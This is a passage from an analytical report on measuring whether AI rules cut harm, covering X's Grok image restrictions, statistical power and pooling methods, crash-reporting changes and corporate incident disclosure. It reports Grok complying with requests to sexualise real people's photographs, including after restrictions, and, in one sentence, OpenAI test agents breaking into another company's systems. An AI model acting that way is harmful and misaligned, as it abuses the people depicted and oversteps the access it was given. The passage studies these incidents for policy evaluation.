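A craze can also end that fast on its own, though. X acted at the height of a scandal, when regression to the mean is most likely, and none of these studies gives a share for the months before December. Users may have become bored, or stopped once prosecutors and journalists took an interest. Evidence from the days just before the first limit makes these explanations less likely. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's 65% is an average up to 8 January. CIR's *Grok'd* found more than 1,600 requests for altered images of people in a single hour on 7 January, so the craze was apparently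 still going two days before X restricted it.

It is less clear which restriction worked. AI Forensics measured the low share on or before the day X announced its block on revealing edits. Either X had introduced the block before announcing it, as AI Forensics suspects, or the subscription requirement lowered the share.

After the subscription requirement, verified users, who pay for their accounts, went from generating 22% of images to virtually all of them. For this change alone to bring the share from 53% to 10%, it would have had to be about 10% among subscribers all along and about 65% among everyone else (0.22 × 10 + 0.78 × 65 ≈ 53). That seems a large difference between two groups using the same tool during the same craze. AI Forensics could check by splitting its December sample into subscribers and non-subscribers.

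The number of sexualised images probably fell further than their share of all images. If subscribers kept generating images at their old pace and everyone else stopped, total output would have dropped to 22% of its earlier level. The sexualised share fell to no more than 19% of its earlier level (10/53), so the number of sexualised images would have fallen to about 4% (0.22 × 0.19). This estimate is rough because some people may have subscribed to keep generating images.

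### The later figure of 3%

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Among 50,041 conversations in which Grok generated an image, they confirmed 1,526 cases (3.05%) in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok complied. The share is 2.94% without the 57 requests in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

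The 10% and 3% figures measure different things, so they do not show a further decline. AI Forensics counted every image of a person in minimal attire, whether or not the person was real or had agreed. Fontana and colleagues counted only cases with an explicit request and a real person, so their figure would have been lower even on the same day. They say that, without data from before the restrictions, they cannot tell whether the problem had grown or shrunk. Their prompts for labelling conversations are public, and running them on December's requests and images would provide the missing baseline.

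Their rate could also be too low. They couldn't retrieve the images for another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. If all of those had been abusive, the rate would be 5.8%.

The study does show that X's block was incomplete. "Bikini" was one of the most common words in the December requests, and X named bikinis as an example of what it would stop. In February and March, only 5% of the confirmed cases involved a specific request for swimwear, while 54% involved a sexualised outfit of any kind, including bunny and maid costumes as well as bikinis. Users may have switched to clothes that X's filter didn't recognise, although the two studies sorted requests differently. Nine users were responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases.

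### The app and the website

All these measurements concern Grok's public account on X. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that when X introduced the subscription requirement, the separate Grok app still let people generate pictures without paying. CIR found that the Grok website did not require a login. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and reported that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual acts and was far more explicit than what the X account typically produced.

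Reuters reporters also tested the chatbot in private conversations by asking it to undress or sexualise them in their own photographs. It complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, according to dev.ua's *Despite Musk's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*. Five months later, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) relayed a report that sexual and other adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic.

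This evidence does not show how many people moved from X to the app, because the figures are not comparable with one another and much adult content involves no real person. But the total number of sexual deepfakes could still have fallen much less than the number on X. The Take It Down study has the opposite problem, since it counted posts on the sites people might have moved to but not on the site that closed.

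The restrictions would still have been of some use even if everyone they blocked had switched to other apps. On X, the altered picture appeared publicly under the woman's own post, where her friends and colleagues could see it. A picture made in a private app may never reach her or anyone she knows, though its maker can still publish it.

An incident database would not have shown most of the change. The OECD's monitor has one entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), that covers about three million images. Another, *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), covers the reporters' experiment. A monthly series built from these two entries would show one incident in January and one in February.

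### Country blocks as a possible control

X's country-level blocking could provide the control that the Grok evidence lacks. An analyst would compare sexualised images requested by users in the blocked countries with those requested elsewhere, before and after 14 January. A fading craze or a worldwide change to the model would affect both groups, and difference-in-differences would remove that effect if it was proportionally the same in each.

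The comparison would measure only the additional effect of the country block, because the subscription requirement and the block on revealing edits applied everywhere. That effect may be hard to detect because the share of images showing minimal attire was already below 10% when X announced the measure, leaving little to prevent.

Indonesia and Malaysia offer a sharper contrast because both blocked Grok entirely on the weekend of 10 and 11 January. For three or four days, users there had no lawful access, while subscribers in other countries could still generate images on X. A comparison over those days would mostly avoid the effects of the measures announced on 14 January, unless X had already introduced them. But the blocks began only a day or two after the subscription requirement, and people could use a virtual private network to appear to be in another country.

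A user in Brazil can alter a photograph of a woman in Britain, so a British block could work perfectly on users in Britain and still leave British women exposed. An analyst should count images by the requester's location to find out whether the block worked, and by the victim's location to find out whom it protected.

Outside researchers can do neither reliably. CIR tried to locate the 20 accounts that had made the most abusive requests and could link only 14 to a single country. X presumably has better information, since it has to estimate where its users are to block by country. In January the European Commission ordered the company to keep its internal documents and data on Grok until the end of 2026.

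## Pooling rules, places and harm types

The studies of the Take It Down Act and of Grok could count thousands of posts or images, but incident databases hold far fewer cases. Analysts can pool data across several rules, places or types of harm, but they then have to make an assumption about how similar the effects are.

### How many incidents a test needs

Suppose an analyst compares two periods of equal length, one before a rule and one after it, and incidents follow no trend. Let n be the number of incidents expected in each period if the rule does nothing. If the rule in fact cuts incidents by 30%, the expected count afterwards is 0.7n. When counts vary only by chance, the variance of a count's logarithm is roughly 1 divided by the expected count, so the log rate ratio has this standard error:

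standard error = √(1/n + 1/(0.7n)) = √(2.43/n)

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power). The logarithm of 0.7 is −0.357, so the standard error can be at most 0.357/2.8, or 0.127. That gives:

n = 2.43/0.127² ≈ 150

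The time needed to collect 150 incidents depends on the type of harm. In the AI Incident Database, Abraham and colleagues found an average of 0.62 self-driving incidents a month, against 13.2 deepfake incidents a month between February and September 2025. The table shows the same calculation for other effect sizes.

| True reduction | Incidents needed in each period | Length of each period for deepfakes | Length of each period for self-driving cars |
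|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 4 months | 7 years |
| 30% | 150 | 11 months | 20 years |
| 16% | 570 | 3.6 years | 76 years |
| 10% | 1,490 | 9.4 years | 200 years |

These are best-case figures. Abraham and colleagues measured an overdispersion factor of 1.85 for deepfakes, which raises the 11 months to 21, and estimating a trend takes even more data. The deepfake count is also a worldwide total. Even if all of those incidents had happened in the United States, an average state would have had about one every four months, and a test of one state's law would need 47 years of data both before and after the law.

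### Partial pooling

An analyst with several similar rules could estimate each one's effect separately, but most of the estimates would be too noisy to use. An analyst who adds all the incidents together and estimates one effect assumes that every rule worked equally well. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates the effects together and pulls each one towards their average, with the noisiest estimates moving furthest.

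The usual tool is a hierarchical model, which has two levels:

estimate_j ~ Normal(θ_j, s_j²)

θ_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here θ_j is the true log rate ratio for rule j, and s_j is the standard error of its estimate. The true effects vary around a mean, μ, with a standard deviation of τ. For a given τ, the best estimate of μ is an average in which each rule has a weight of 1/(s_j² + τ²). The pooled effect for each rule is then:

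pooled effect_j = μ + [τ²/(τ² + s_j²)] × (estimate_j − μ)

The fraction in square brackets is the share of a rule's distance from the mean that remains after pooling. Suppose three countries pass similar bans on sexual deepfakes, and τ is 0.15.

| Country | Separate estimate | Standard error | Weight | Share of distance kept | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50 (39% fewer incidents) | 0.40 | 5.5 | 12% | −0.14 (13% fewer) |
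| B | −0.10 (10% fewer) | 0.10 | 30.8 | 69% | −0.10 (9% fewer) |
| C | +0.20 (22% more) | 0.30 | 8.9 | 20% | −0.03 (3% fewer) |

The mean is −0.09, with a standard error of 0.15. Taken separately, the estimates seem to show that the ban worked very well in country A and failed in country C. Under the model, most of that difference is due to chance, because both estimates are imprecise. Pooling roughly halves A's standard error, from 0.40 to 0.19, but hardly changes B's, which was already small. Pooling also doesn't settle whether such bans work, since the 95% interval for the mean runs from 32% fewer incidents to 22% more.

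This version of the model treats each estimate as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation for very small counts. A log rate ratio is undefined if either period has no incidents, and 57% of the months in the self-driving series have none. A Poisson or negative binomial distribution for the counts is a better first line for the model.

### How much the effects vary

The result depends on τ, and three rules provide very little information about it. The three estimates above differ by about as much as sampling error alone would produce, so they are compatible with a τ of zero, but also with a τ of 0.5.

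| τ | Mean (standard error) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 (0.09) | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0.15 | −0.09 (0.15) | −0.14 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 (0.33) | −0.35 | −0.10 | +0.12 |

The conclusion about B is the same throughout, but country C's ban looks mildly helpful or mildly harmful depending on a number that the data barely constrain.

A Bayesian analysis gives τ a prior, which is a probability distribution describing which values are plausible before anyone looks at the results. Data from thirty rules would largely override a reasonable prior, but with only three rules the estimate depends heavily on it, so the analyst should choose the prior in advance and show the results under at least one alternative. τ is easier to interpret when translated into rate ratios. If τ is 0.15, 95% of true effects lie within a factor of 1.34 of the average. If τ is 0.5, the factor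 is 2.7, which would be a lot for laws with nearly the same text.

Pooling also saves less data when effects vary between rules. If five rules had the same effect, 30 expected incidents per rule would be enough to detect a 30% reduction, because the total would again be 150. With a τ of 0.15, detecting an average reduction of that size takes about 42 expected incidents per rule. That is still far fewer than 150 per rule, and this saving is the main reason to use pooling for AI incidents.

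### Rules that are too unlike to pool

Partial pooling makes sense only if the analyst has no reason, before seeing the results, to expect one rule to have a larger effect than another. Reporting rules and release rules don't meet this condition. If release rules lower the log count by 0.20 and reporting rules raise it by 0.20, the pooled mean is about zero, which describes neither group. The model can instead give each group its own mean, but then each group needs enough rules to estimate it.

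*Regulating AI* (2026) counts one American state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. But even laws on a single subject can differ in important ways. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) lists Virginia's 2019 law, which extended an existing ban on "revenge porn", as the first on sexual deepfakes. California's 2019 law and Illinois's 2023 law let victims sue but carry no criminal penalties, while Texas, New York and Minnesota created criminal offences in 2023. Louisiana's law protects only minors.

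A civil claim is of little use against an anonymous user with no money, so we have good reason to expect civil and criminal laws to have different effects. It would be defensible to use a model with a separate mean effect for each. I would not add the laws on minors to either group, because they cover different victims and should have no effect on a series of adult cases.

The same reasoning applies to types of harm. If a rule requires every image generator to label its output, its effects on fraud and on political disinformation might share a mean, since both depend on people noticing the label. A ban on sexual deepfakes has no such common mechanism, so pooling its effect on sexual images with its effect on fraud would pull the estimate of a real reduction in sexual images towards zero.

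The Take It Down study had results from three forums, but all three covered the same law in the same months. Pooling them by taking an average would reduce the noise from each forum without adding a second test of the law.

### Errors that all the estimates share

Partial pooling reduces errors that differ from one estimate to the next, but not errors that all the estimates share, such as those caused by a change in how a database finds incidents or by a new model becoming available in every country at once.

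Suppose something of this kind raised all three log rate ratios in the example by 0.15, which would increase the rate ratios by about 16%. The observed estimates would be −0.35, +0.05 and +0.35. Their mean would move from −0.09 to +0.06, so an average reduction of 9% would look like an increase of 6%. The standard error would remain 0.15, because the model calculates it from the s_j and τ, which would not change. The spread of the estimates would also stay the same, so the analyst could not detect the shift from the output.

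Adding more rules makes this worse. With ten times as many rules of the same precision, the standard error falls to about 0.05, and the 95% interval (−0.03 to +0.15) no longer contains the true mean of −0.09.

The analyst can add a common error to the model:

estimate_j ~ Normal(θ_j + b, s_j²), with b ~ Normal(0, σ_b²)

The data can't separate b from μ, since both shift every estimate equally, so σ_b has to come from outside evidence or judgement. If σ_b is 0.15, the standard error of the mean rises to 0.21 with three rules and is still 0.16 with thirty. Adding more rules can't bring it below 0.15. Rules that began in different years, in places served by different databases, share fewer errors and improve a pooled analysis more than a larger number that began together.

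### Laws that start at different times

Staggered start dates therefore help, and they also let states that have not yet acted serve as controls for those that have. For decades the standard way to use them was a two-way fixed-effects regression:

Y_st = a_s + g_t + β·Law_st + error

Y_st is the logarithm of the count in state s and year t. The term a_s accounts for permanent differences between states, and g_t accounts for anything that affects all states in a given year. Law_st is 1 once the state's law is in force and 0 before, and β is meant to be the law's average effect.

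The regression works if the effect is immediate and constant, but it can fail badly if the effect changes over time. Suppose a law lowers the log count by 0.10 in its first year and by 0.30 in its second, and nothing else affects the counts.

| State | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a law from year 2 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| B, with a law from year 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |

The law reduces incidents in every state and year in which it applies, yet the regression estimates β as zero. This estimate is the average of two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, A falls by 0.10 and B doesn't change, which correctly gives −0.10. Between years 2 and 3, B falls by 0.10, but the regression now uses A as the control, and A falls by 0.20 because the effect of its own law grows. That comparison gives +0.10. If A's law had worked better, with an effect of −0.40 in year 3, β would be +0.05,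 and the law would appear to increase incidents.

*Certificates without Electrons* (2026), a study of AI-driven power demand, gives the same explanation, that already-treated units act as controls for later ones, and cites both Goodman-Bacon and Callaway and Sant'Anna. Goodman-Bacon breaks β down into all its two-group comparisons and gives the weight on each, which shows how much of an estimate comes from those faulty comparisons. Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid them by estimating a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period, with only places that have no law yet as controls. They then average these effects using weights that the analyst chooses.

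In the example, their method would compare A with B in year 2 and give the correct estimate, −0.10. It would give no estimate for year 3, because every state has a law by then. *Certificates without Electrons* uses another fix, stacked difference-in-differences, which builds a separate data set with its own comparison group for each start date, then estimates them together.

These repairs need places without the rule, and for sexual deepfakes there are fewer and fewer of them. MultiState reports that lawmakers in 22 states passed 29 laws on such images in 2024 alone, and that more than half of states now criminalise them. The federal Take It Down Act has also applied in every state since 2025. A staggered analysis would have to rely mainly on the years up to 2024, when the AI Incident Database recorded fewer than seven deepfake incidents a month worldwide.

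The repairs work well when there is plenty of data. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* used 279,131 petitions in its staggered comparison, from the 65 weeks before the AI tool's release and the 11 weeks after it.

### What simulations of gun laws found

Many studies have estimated the effects of American gun laws that states adopted at different times, and their results contradict each other. *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths* (Schell, Griffin and Morral, 2018), a RAND report, tested the statistical methods these studies use. It took real firearm death rates for the 50 states from 1979 to 2014 and assigned imaginary laws to randomly chosen states on random dates. Some of these laws had no effect. Others raised or lowered deaths by the equivalent of 1,000 a year nationwide, about 3%. The number of adopting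 states was three, 15 or 35, and the effect was either immediate or spread over five years. The study ran more than 100 methods on 5,000 data sets for each combination of these conditions.

When the law had no effect, a test at the 5% threshold should still find one 5% of the time. The standard two-way fixed-effects regression, weighted by population, found one 62% of the time because it doesn't account for the strong autocorrelation in a state's annual death rates. Changing effects can't explain this, since there were no effects, and the corrections for staggered dates do not by themselves solve the problem. Researchers usually deal with it by "clustering" the standard errors, which allows for related errors within a state, but that only reduced the false positive rate to 20%.

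The best method, a negative binomial model, had a false-positive rate of only 3% but often missed real effects. It predicts each year's deaths from the previous year's rate and tests whether deaths changed more than expected as the law took effect. The table gives the share of simulations in which each method found a significant effect in the right direction, after Schell and colleagues adjusted every method to a true false-positive rate of 5%.

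| States with the law | Average of all methods | Best method, immediate effect | Best method, effect over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 8% | 5% |
| 15 | 12% | 27% | 12% |
| 35 | 21% | 50% | 22% |

Low power also makes the significant results misleading. With three states and a five-year phase-in, 18% of the best method's significant results pointed in the wrong direction, as did up to 37% for other methods. Nearly all significant estimates exaggerated the effect, because an accurate estimate was too small to reach significance. Schell and colleagues advise against significance tests until about 20 states have adopted a law. They also consider their power estimates optimistic, because states don't adopt real laws at random and nobody knows exactly how fast those laws take effect.

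They also tried partial pooling, estimating the effect separately in each state and combining the estimates by meta-analysis. The tests almost always showed that the effects differed between states, although the simulation had made them identical, and almost always detected an average effect when there was none. This was probably because the standard errors for single states were far too small. A hierarchical model takes each standard error s_j as given, so it would have the same problem. The researchers dropped the approach without trying every version of it, and suspect that such models are hard to get right. It is safer to fit the counts from all the states in one model that includes the autocorrelation.

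A ban on an AI product might plausibly cut its harms by 30%, ten times the effect in the gun-death simulations, which would make the effect easier to detect. But the United States had about 30,000 gun deaths a year, and death certificates record virtually all of them, whereas the AI Incident Database was adding about 160 deepfake incidents a year in 2025. The method that did best in the simulations also may not be the best one for AI incidents. Schell and colleagues expect it to do worse where one year's figure is less useful for predicting the next, and Abraham and colleagues found that a shock to the monthly count in the self-driving series disappears almost completely within a month. Anyone planning to pool AI laws should repeat the simulations by adding imaginary laws to the actual incident series. *Statistical methods to estimate the impact of gun policy on gun violence* (2024) offers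 a framework for planning the study as if it were a trial of the policy.

Because of the low power, the RAND team recommended Bayesian methods, which report the range of plausible effects instead of whether an effect is statistically significant. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) applied these methods to data from 1979 to 2019 and estimated the effects of laws both individually and jointly. Concord Monitor's *Safe storage and minimum age gun laws would curb violence, study says* reports the main result, that firearm mortality was 20% lower under the most restrictive set of laws than under the most permissive. Several small effects can add up to one large enough to measure. This might also be true of a state's AI laws, though a legislature could not tell from a joint estimate which of them to keep.

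### State laws on AI in elections

At least one study, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), has applied a pooled state-law model to AI. The researchers collected websites, emails and posts on X from candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025, and used AI detectors to score each campaign from 0 (no AI-generated content) to 1 (all AI-generated). They then used a two-way fixed-effects regression to compare candidates before and after their state passed a law on deceptive AI content in elections. Fourteen states changed status during the period, the minimum the researchers had set in advance.

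| Candidates | Estimated effect on the score | 95% interval | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 | 817 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 | 6,205 |
| Municipal | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 | 144 |
| All | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 | 7,175 |

Gueorguieva and colleagues write that candidates in regulated states used modestly less AI content but that this was "confined to federal candidates". The table doesn't support that contrast. The estimate for state candidates is less precise but almost as large as the federal one, and the difference of 0.009 is well within the margin of error. If a hierarchical model pooled the three groups with a τ of 0.02, the effects would be −0.031, −0.025 and −0.016. This calculation wrongly treats the groups as independent, though they come from the same states, but it is still more sensible than concluding that one group had an effect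 and the other two had none.

The federal result is also weaker than its interval suggests. The regression can estimate a law's effect only from states where some candidates ran under the law and others ran without it. All but 18 of the 956 candidates in the study's federal races ran in 2024, so the estimate seems to depend almost entirely on a few special elections. The estimated effect is also suspiciously large. Candidates for the House of Representatives had an average score of 0.062 in 2024, and a fall of 0.035 would be more than half of that, even though the laws mostly cover deceptive content and often apply only in the last months of a campaign. It looks more like the exaggeration that Schell and colleagues found among significant results at low power.

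The researchers clustered their standard errors by state. In the gun-law simulations with 15 adopting states, fixed-effects models with clustered errors still had false-positive rates of 9% to 18%. Gueorguieva and colleagues report no correction for staggered start dates, although that may matter less because many states had no such law and could serve as controls throughout. They also could not separate laws that require disclosure from laws that prohibit deceptive content, since only two states had prohibitions and neither changed status.

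A second regression in the same study that relies more on differences between states gave the opposite result. Campaigns had 6% more AI content under disclosure laws and 15% more under prohibitions. This may be because states where campaigns already used more AI were more likely to pass these laws.

Gueorguieva and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour, and offer them as a baseline for future elections. The score they measured could also miss a law's effect, because most AI-generated campaign text is legal and harmless. A law could eliminate deceptive deepfakes without noticeably changing the score.

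## Whether a change in the count is a change in harm or in reporting

Every estimate so far has been about recorded incidents, whose expected number is the product of exposure, harm per use (harmful events per mile, user or query) and the recording share. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the three changes add:

change in log(records) = change in log(exposure) + change in log(harm per use) + change in log(recording share)

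The count gives only the total on the left. Collecting more months of data does not help, because each month adds one new total and three new unknowns. Data on use determine the first term. The recording share is harder to determine because there is no list of unrecorded events.

A control series can't remove a change in recording that the rule itself causes, because the rule doesn't affect the control. Reporting rules are meant to change what gets recorded, but release rules may also do so unintentionally. For example, a ban on sexual deepfakes could encourage victims to come forward, or drive the images into private groups where no journalist sees them.

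In the invented example, the controlled comparison gave a rate ratio of 0.77. The correction for recording is:

rate ratio for harmful events = rate ratio for records × (share before ÷ share after)

Suppose the database recorded half of all harmful events before the rule. If the rule raises that share to 60%, the ratio for harmful events is 0.64, a 36% reduction in harm. If the rule makes companies more secretive and the share falls to 40%, the ratio is 0.96, a 4% reduction. At about 38%, the rule has prevented nothing. The counts alone would not show whether the share had changed.

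### The US crash-reporting order

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered named companies to report crashes involving vehicles with automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, as in a robotaxi. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. According to *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023), companies had to report every known crash involving an automated driving system, but only known severe crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance. They did not have to report mileage.

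The order's register has no trend from before the order. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the agency's older reporting rules covered a limited set of deaths and injuries, and that those reports did not identify vehicles with automated systems. Hundreds of crashes therefore appeared in the record after June 2021 almost entirely because a larger share of crashes was being recorded.

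NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, April 2023 and April 2025. The agency says that the definition of a crash has been consistent since 2021, and that the definition of when a company has "notice" of a crash has been generally consistent. The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, changed much of the rest of the order.

| Requirement | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report in one day, update within ten | Report in five days; the vehicle must have struck the road user |
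| Air bag deployment | Report in five days | No change |
| A vehicle towed away, nothing worse | Report in five days | Report in five days for automated driving systems; no report for Level 2 |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Report all of them monthly | Report monthly if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| Several companies linked to one crash | Each reports | Usually only one reports |
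| A month without crashes | File a report anyway | No report |

Some of these changes lower the count without making the roads safer. Suppose automated driving systems have 100 crashes a month, and 20 of them are reported by two companies, which makes 120 reports. In another 15 crashes, each reported once, another car bumps the automated one and does less than $1,000 of damage. The new terms drop the second reports and those 15 crashes, so the same 100 crashes produce 85 reports. The number of reports would fall by 29%, and by 15% even if duplicates had already been removed from the earlier count.

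The longer deadline matters less. It can push a report into the next month, but analysts can avoid that problem by sorting crashes by the month they happened. Sorting by type of system is harder. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's page for the data, warns that companies sometimes filed Level 2 crashes as automated-driving crashes, and the reverse. In its charts, the agency used to sort vehicles by whether they were equipped with an automated driving system. It now sorts them by which system was engaged before the crash and leaves out reports where that is unknown.

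### What the crash counts look like across the break

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how far the June 2025 changes lowered the count. The available totals suggest that growth more than offset any reduction. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) combined the files from before and after the amendment and found 2,450 distinct crashes of automated driving systems, 828 of them by the end of 2024. That is about 20 a month from July 2021 to December 2024, and more than 70 a month since.

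The combined data show the same pattern. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) used 2,703 rows for both kinds of vehicle up to July 2024, or roughly 73 a month. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) forecasts 5,425 crashes of automated driving systems and 3,704 Level 2 crashes a year, about 760 a month in all. The forecasts allow for wider adoption, although NHTSA says the Level 2 figure fits what it has received under the new terms. The forecast for automated driving systems is several times the recent pace in Jang's data, probably because of some difference in scope as well as expected growth.

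A narrower definition can't explain a tenfold increase. The obvious explanation is that more vehicles are on the road, but without mileage an analyst can't rule out worse driving or better detection. These averages are far too coarse to reveal a step in June 2025. NHTSA publishes the month of each crash, so an analyst could build the monthly series, preferably leaving out June, which falls under both sets of terms.

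NHTSA acknowledges that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, even if their cars are equally safe. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, so the manufacturer may never hear of a crash, or may not learn that driver assistance was on. If a manufacturer fits better data links to each new model, the share of crashes it records rises every year even though the rule hasn't changed. An interrupted time series would count that rise as part of the trend in crashes.

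The list of companies that must report can also change. The current order names 106 companies, down from about 114 in the previous version, and a new developer doesn't have to report under it until NHTSA adds it to the list. Companies must report crashes they have only been told about, because an allegation counts as notice. Some reports may therefore describe a crash inaccurately or involve one in which the automation played no part. The three-factor formula doesn't account for these reports or for duplicates, so an analyst has to remove both before using it.

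The agency uses the reports as an early warning of defects and asks for mileage only when it follows up. It says it did not design the order for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between watching for incidents and comparing the safety of systems, which requires a model of exposure. A register can be good for spotting incidents but nearly useless for comparing safety.

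In 2026, commenters asked NHTSA to change the rule that a system counts as engaged if it was on within 30 seconds of the crash. The agency declined, partly because a significant change could make it harder to compare trends with earlier versions. It had nevertheless made larger changes in 2025, and it now plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which may introduce another break in the data.

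### A press record against an official one

Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which is based on press reports, with the collision reports that companies must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The comparison runs from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, although they give its length as 85.

The database recorded zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was 0.12. Allowing for late press coverage raised it only to 0.20, at a delay of two months, and it was not significant at any delay up to six months. When the researchers sorted each month of each series into one of their six phases, the two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. That is a score of 0.06 on the usual scale for agreement,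 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An algorithm that looks for lasting shifts found five in the official series and three in the press series. Only two appeared in both series, in February 2021 and November 2024.

Part of this mismatch is noise. Over its full length, the press series has a mean of 0.62 incidents a month and a variance of 0.75. Chance alone would produce a variance of 0.62, so changes in the underlying rate account for only about 17% of the variation. Even a perfect measure of that rate would therefore have a correlation of at most about 0.4 (the square root of 0.17) with the press series. The measured correlation of 0.12 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.3. The two records also differ in scope, since the state collects reports of minor bumps in California and the press covers newsworthy events anywhere.

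The press may therefore follow crashes somewhat better than 0.12 suggests, but its series is still too sparse for judging a rule.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is a more worrying case because the two records moved in opposite directions. In October 2023 one of its cars reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, and Cruise suspended operations. Officially recorded collisions involving its cars fell from between six and eight a month to nearly none. The press-based series, which includes all companies, rose by 0.37 standard deviations in the following six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute this rise to a surge in press coverage.

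That rise was well within the range of chance. Still, an analyst with only the press record would have found no sign of the suspension, while the algorithm detected a clear break in Cruise's official series within three months of it. In the formula, the suspension cut exposure almost to zero, and the scandal raised the recording share for the industry. Neither change is evidence of how safely Cruise's cars drove per mile.

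Frontier AI had a similar surge of attention in 2026. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's systems, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. These incidents form a peak in the summer, just before October's federal reporting requirement, if an analyst dates them by disclosure. Even if the analyst dates them by occurrence, companies have searched the months before October unusually thoroughly. Either way, a fall afterwards could mean only that companies were searching less thoroughly.

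### What companies tell investors

Corporate filings can record a very small share of known incidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the United States and searched the companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, from the 12 months after each incident. Four incidents (1.3%) appeared specifically, and three more appeared indirectly, through a lawsuit or other legal consequence.

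Company warnings about AI risks accompanied 278 of the incidents, but only 84 of those warnings matched both the technology and the harm. The few substantive disclosures mostly involved money or formal proceedings, including reported effects of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise. Chincholikar and Chawla found no sign that companies were more likely to disclose more severe incidents, although seven disclosures are too few to test this properly.

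*Whose Risks Count?*, by a second team (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), examined a larger sample of 1,901 incidents from three databases and found almost the same figure. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. This is not evidence that they broke the law, because companies must tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, and most harm to other people costs the company little.

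Allmendinger and colleagues also checked whether filings at least warned of the type of risk involved. Filings did so for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem or to democratic processes. With a gap this large, a change in the mix of harms changes the overall share covered even if companies disclose risks as before. If half of all incidents were system failures and half were harms to society, filings would cover about 35% of them. If only a quarter were system failures and the rest were harms to society, filings would cover about 18%.

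Chincholikar and Chawla offer their result as a baseline for judging later reporting rules. That baseline is good enough to detect a large change. If a new duty raised specific disclosure from 1.3% to 10%, about 110 matched incidents in each period would be enough to detect the rise four times out of five. Detecting a doubling would take about 1,800 in each period. Such a test would measure whether companies had started to disclose, which is what a reporting rule directly requires, but not whether anyone was safer.

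In their review of earlier research, Allmendinger and colleagues note that injuries at US mines fell after a rule required operators to include their safety records in financial filings. The rule made existing records more visible, and the mines presumably went on counting injuries as before. A recorded fall in injuries is easier to believe when the rule has not changed how injuries are counted.

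Companies' warnings about cyber risk used to be associated with later breaches. After the SEC issued guidance in 2011, companies began to include such warnings whatever their exposure, and the association weakened. An AI reporting rule with heavy penalties for failing to report could likewise make the register grow quickly but become less informative, if firms respond by reporting every odd output.

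### Severe outcomes and events the rule cannot affect

One remedy is to count only outcomes that are hard to hide, because most of them are already recorded and better reporting can add few more. If a register already contains 90% of fatal crashes, better reporting can raise its count by at most 11% (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11), whereas the count in a register that contains half of all minor collisions could double with no increase in collisions. Concealment could still lower the count, for example if a company began to hide deaths.

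For automated driving systems, an analyst who kept only the crashes that meet the criteria for a five-day report would lose a tolerable amount of data. NHTSA expects 2,810 of the 5,425 crashes a year to meet those criteria, which is about half. These criteria also changed little in June 2025. For Level 2 systems, the analyst would have to remove the older crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing.

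Severe outcomes can also help to estimate the change in recording. If the rule reduces severe and minor harm by the same proportion, and nearly all severe events enter the record both before and after it, then:

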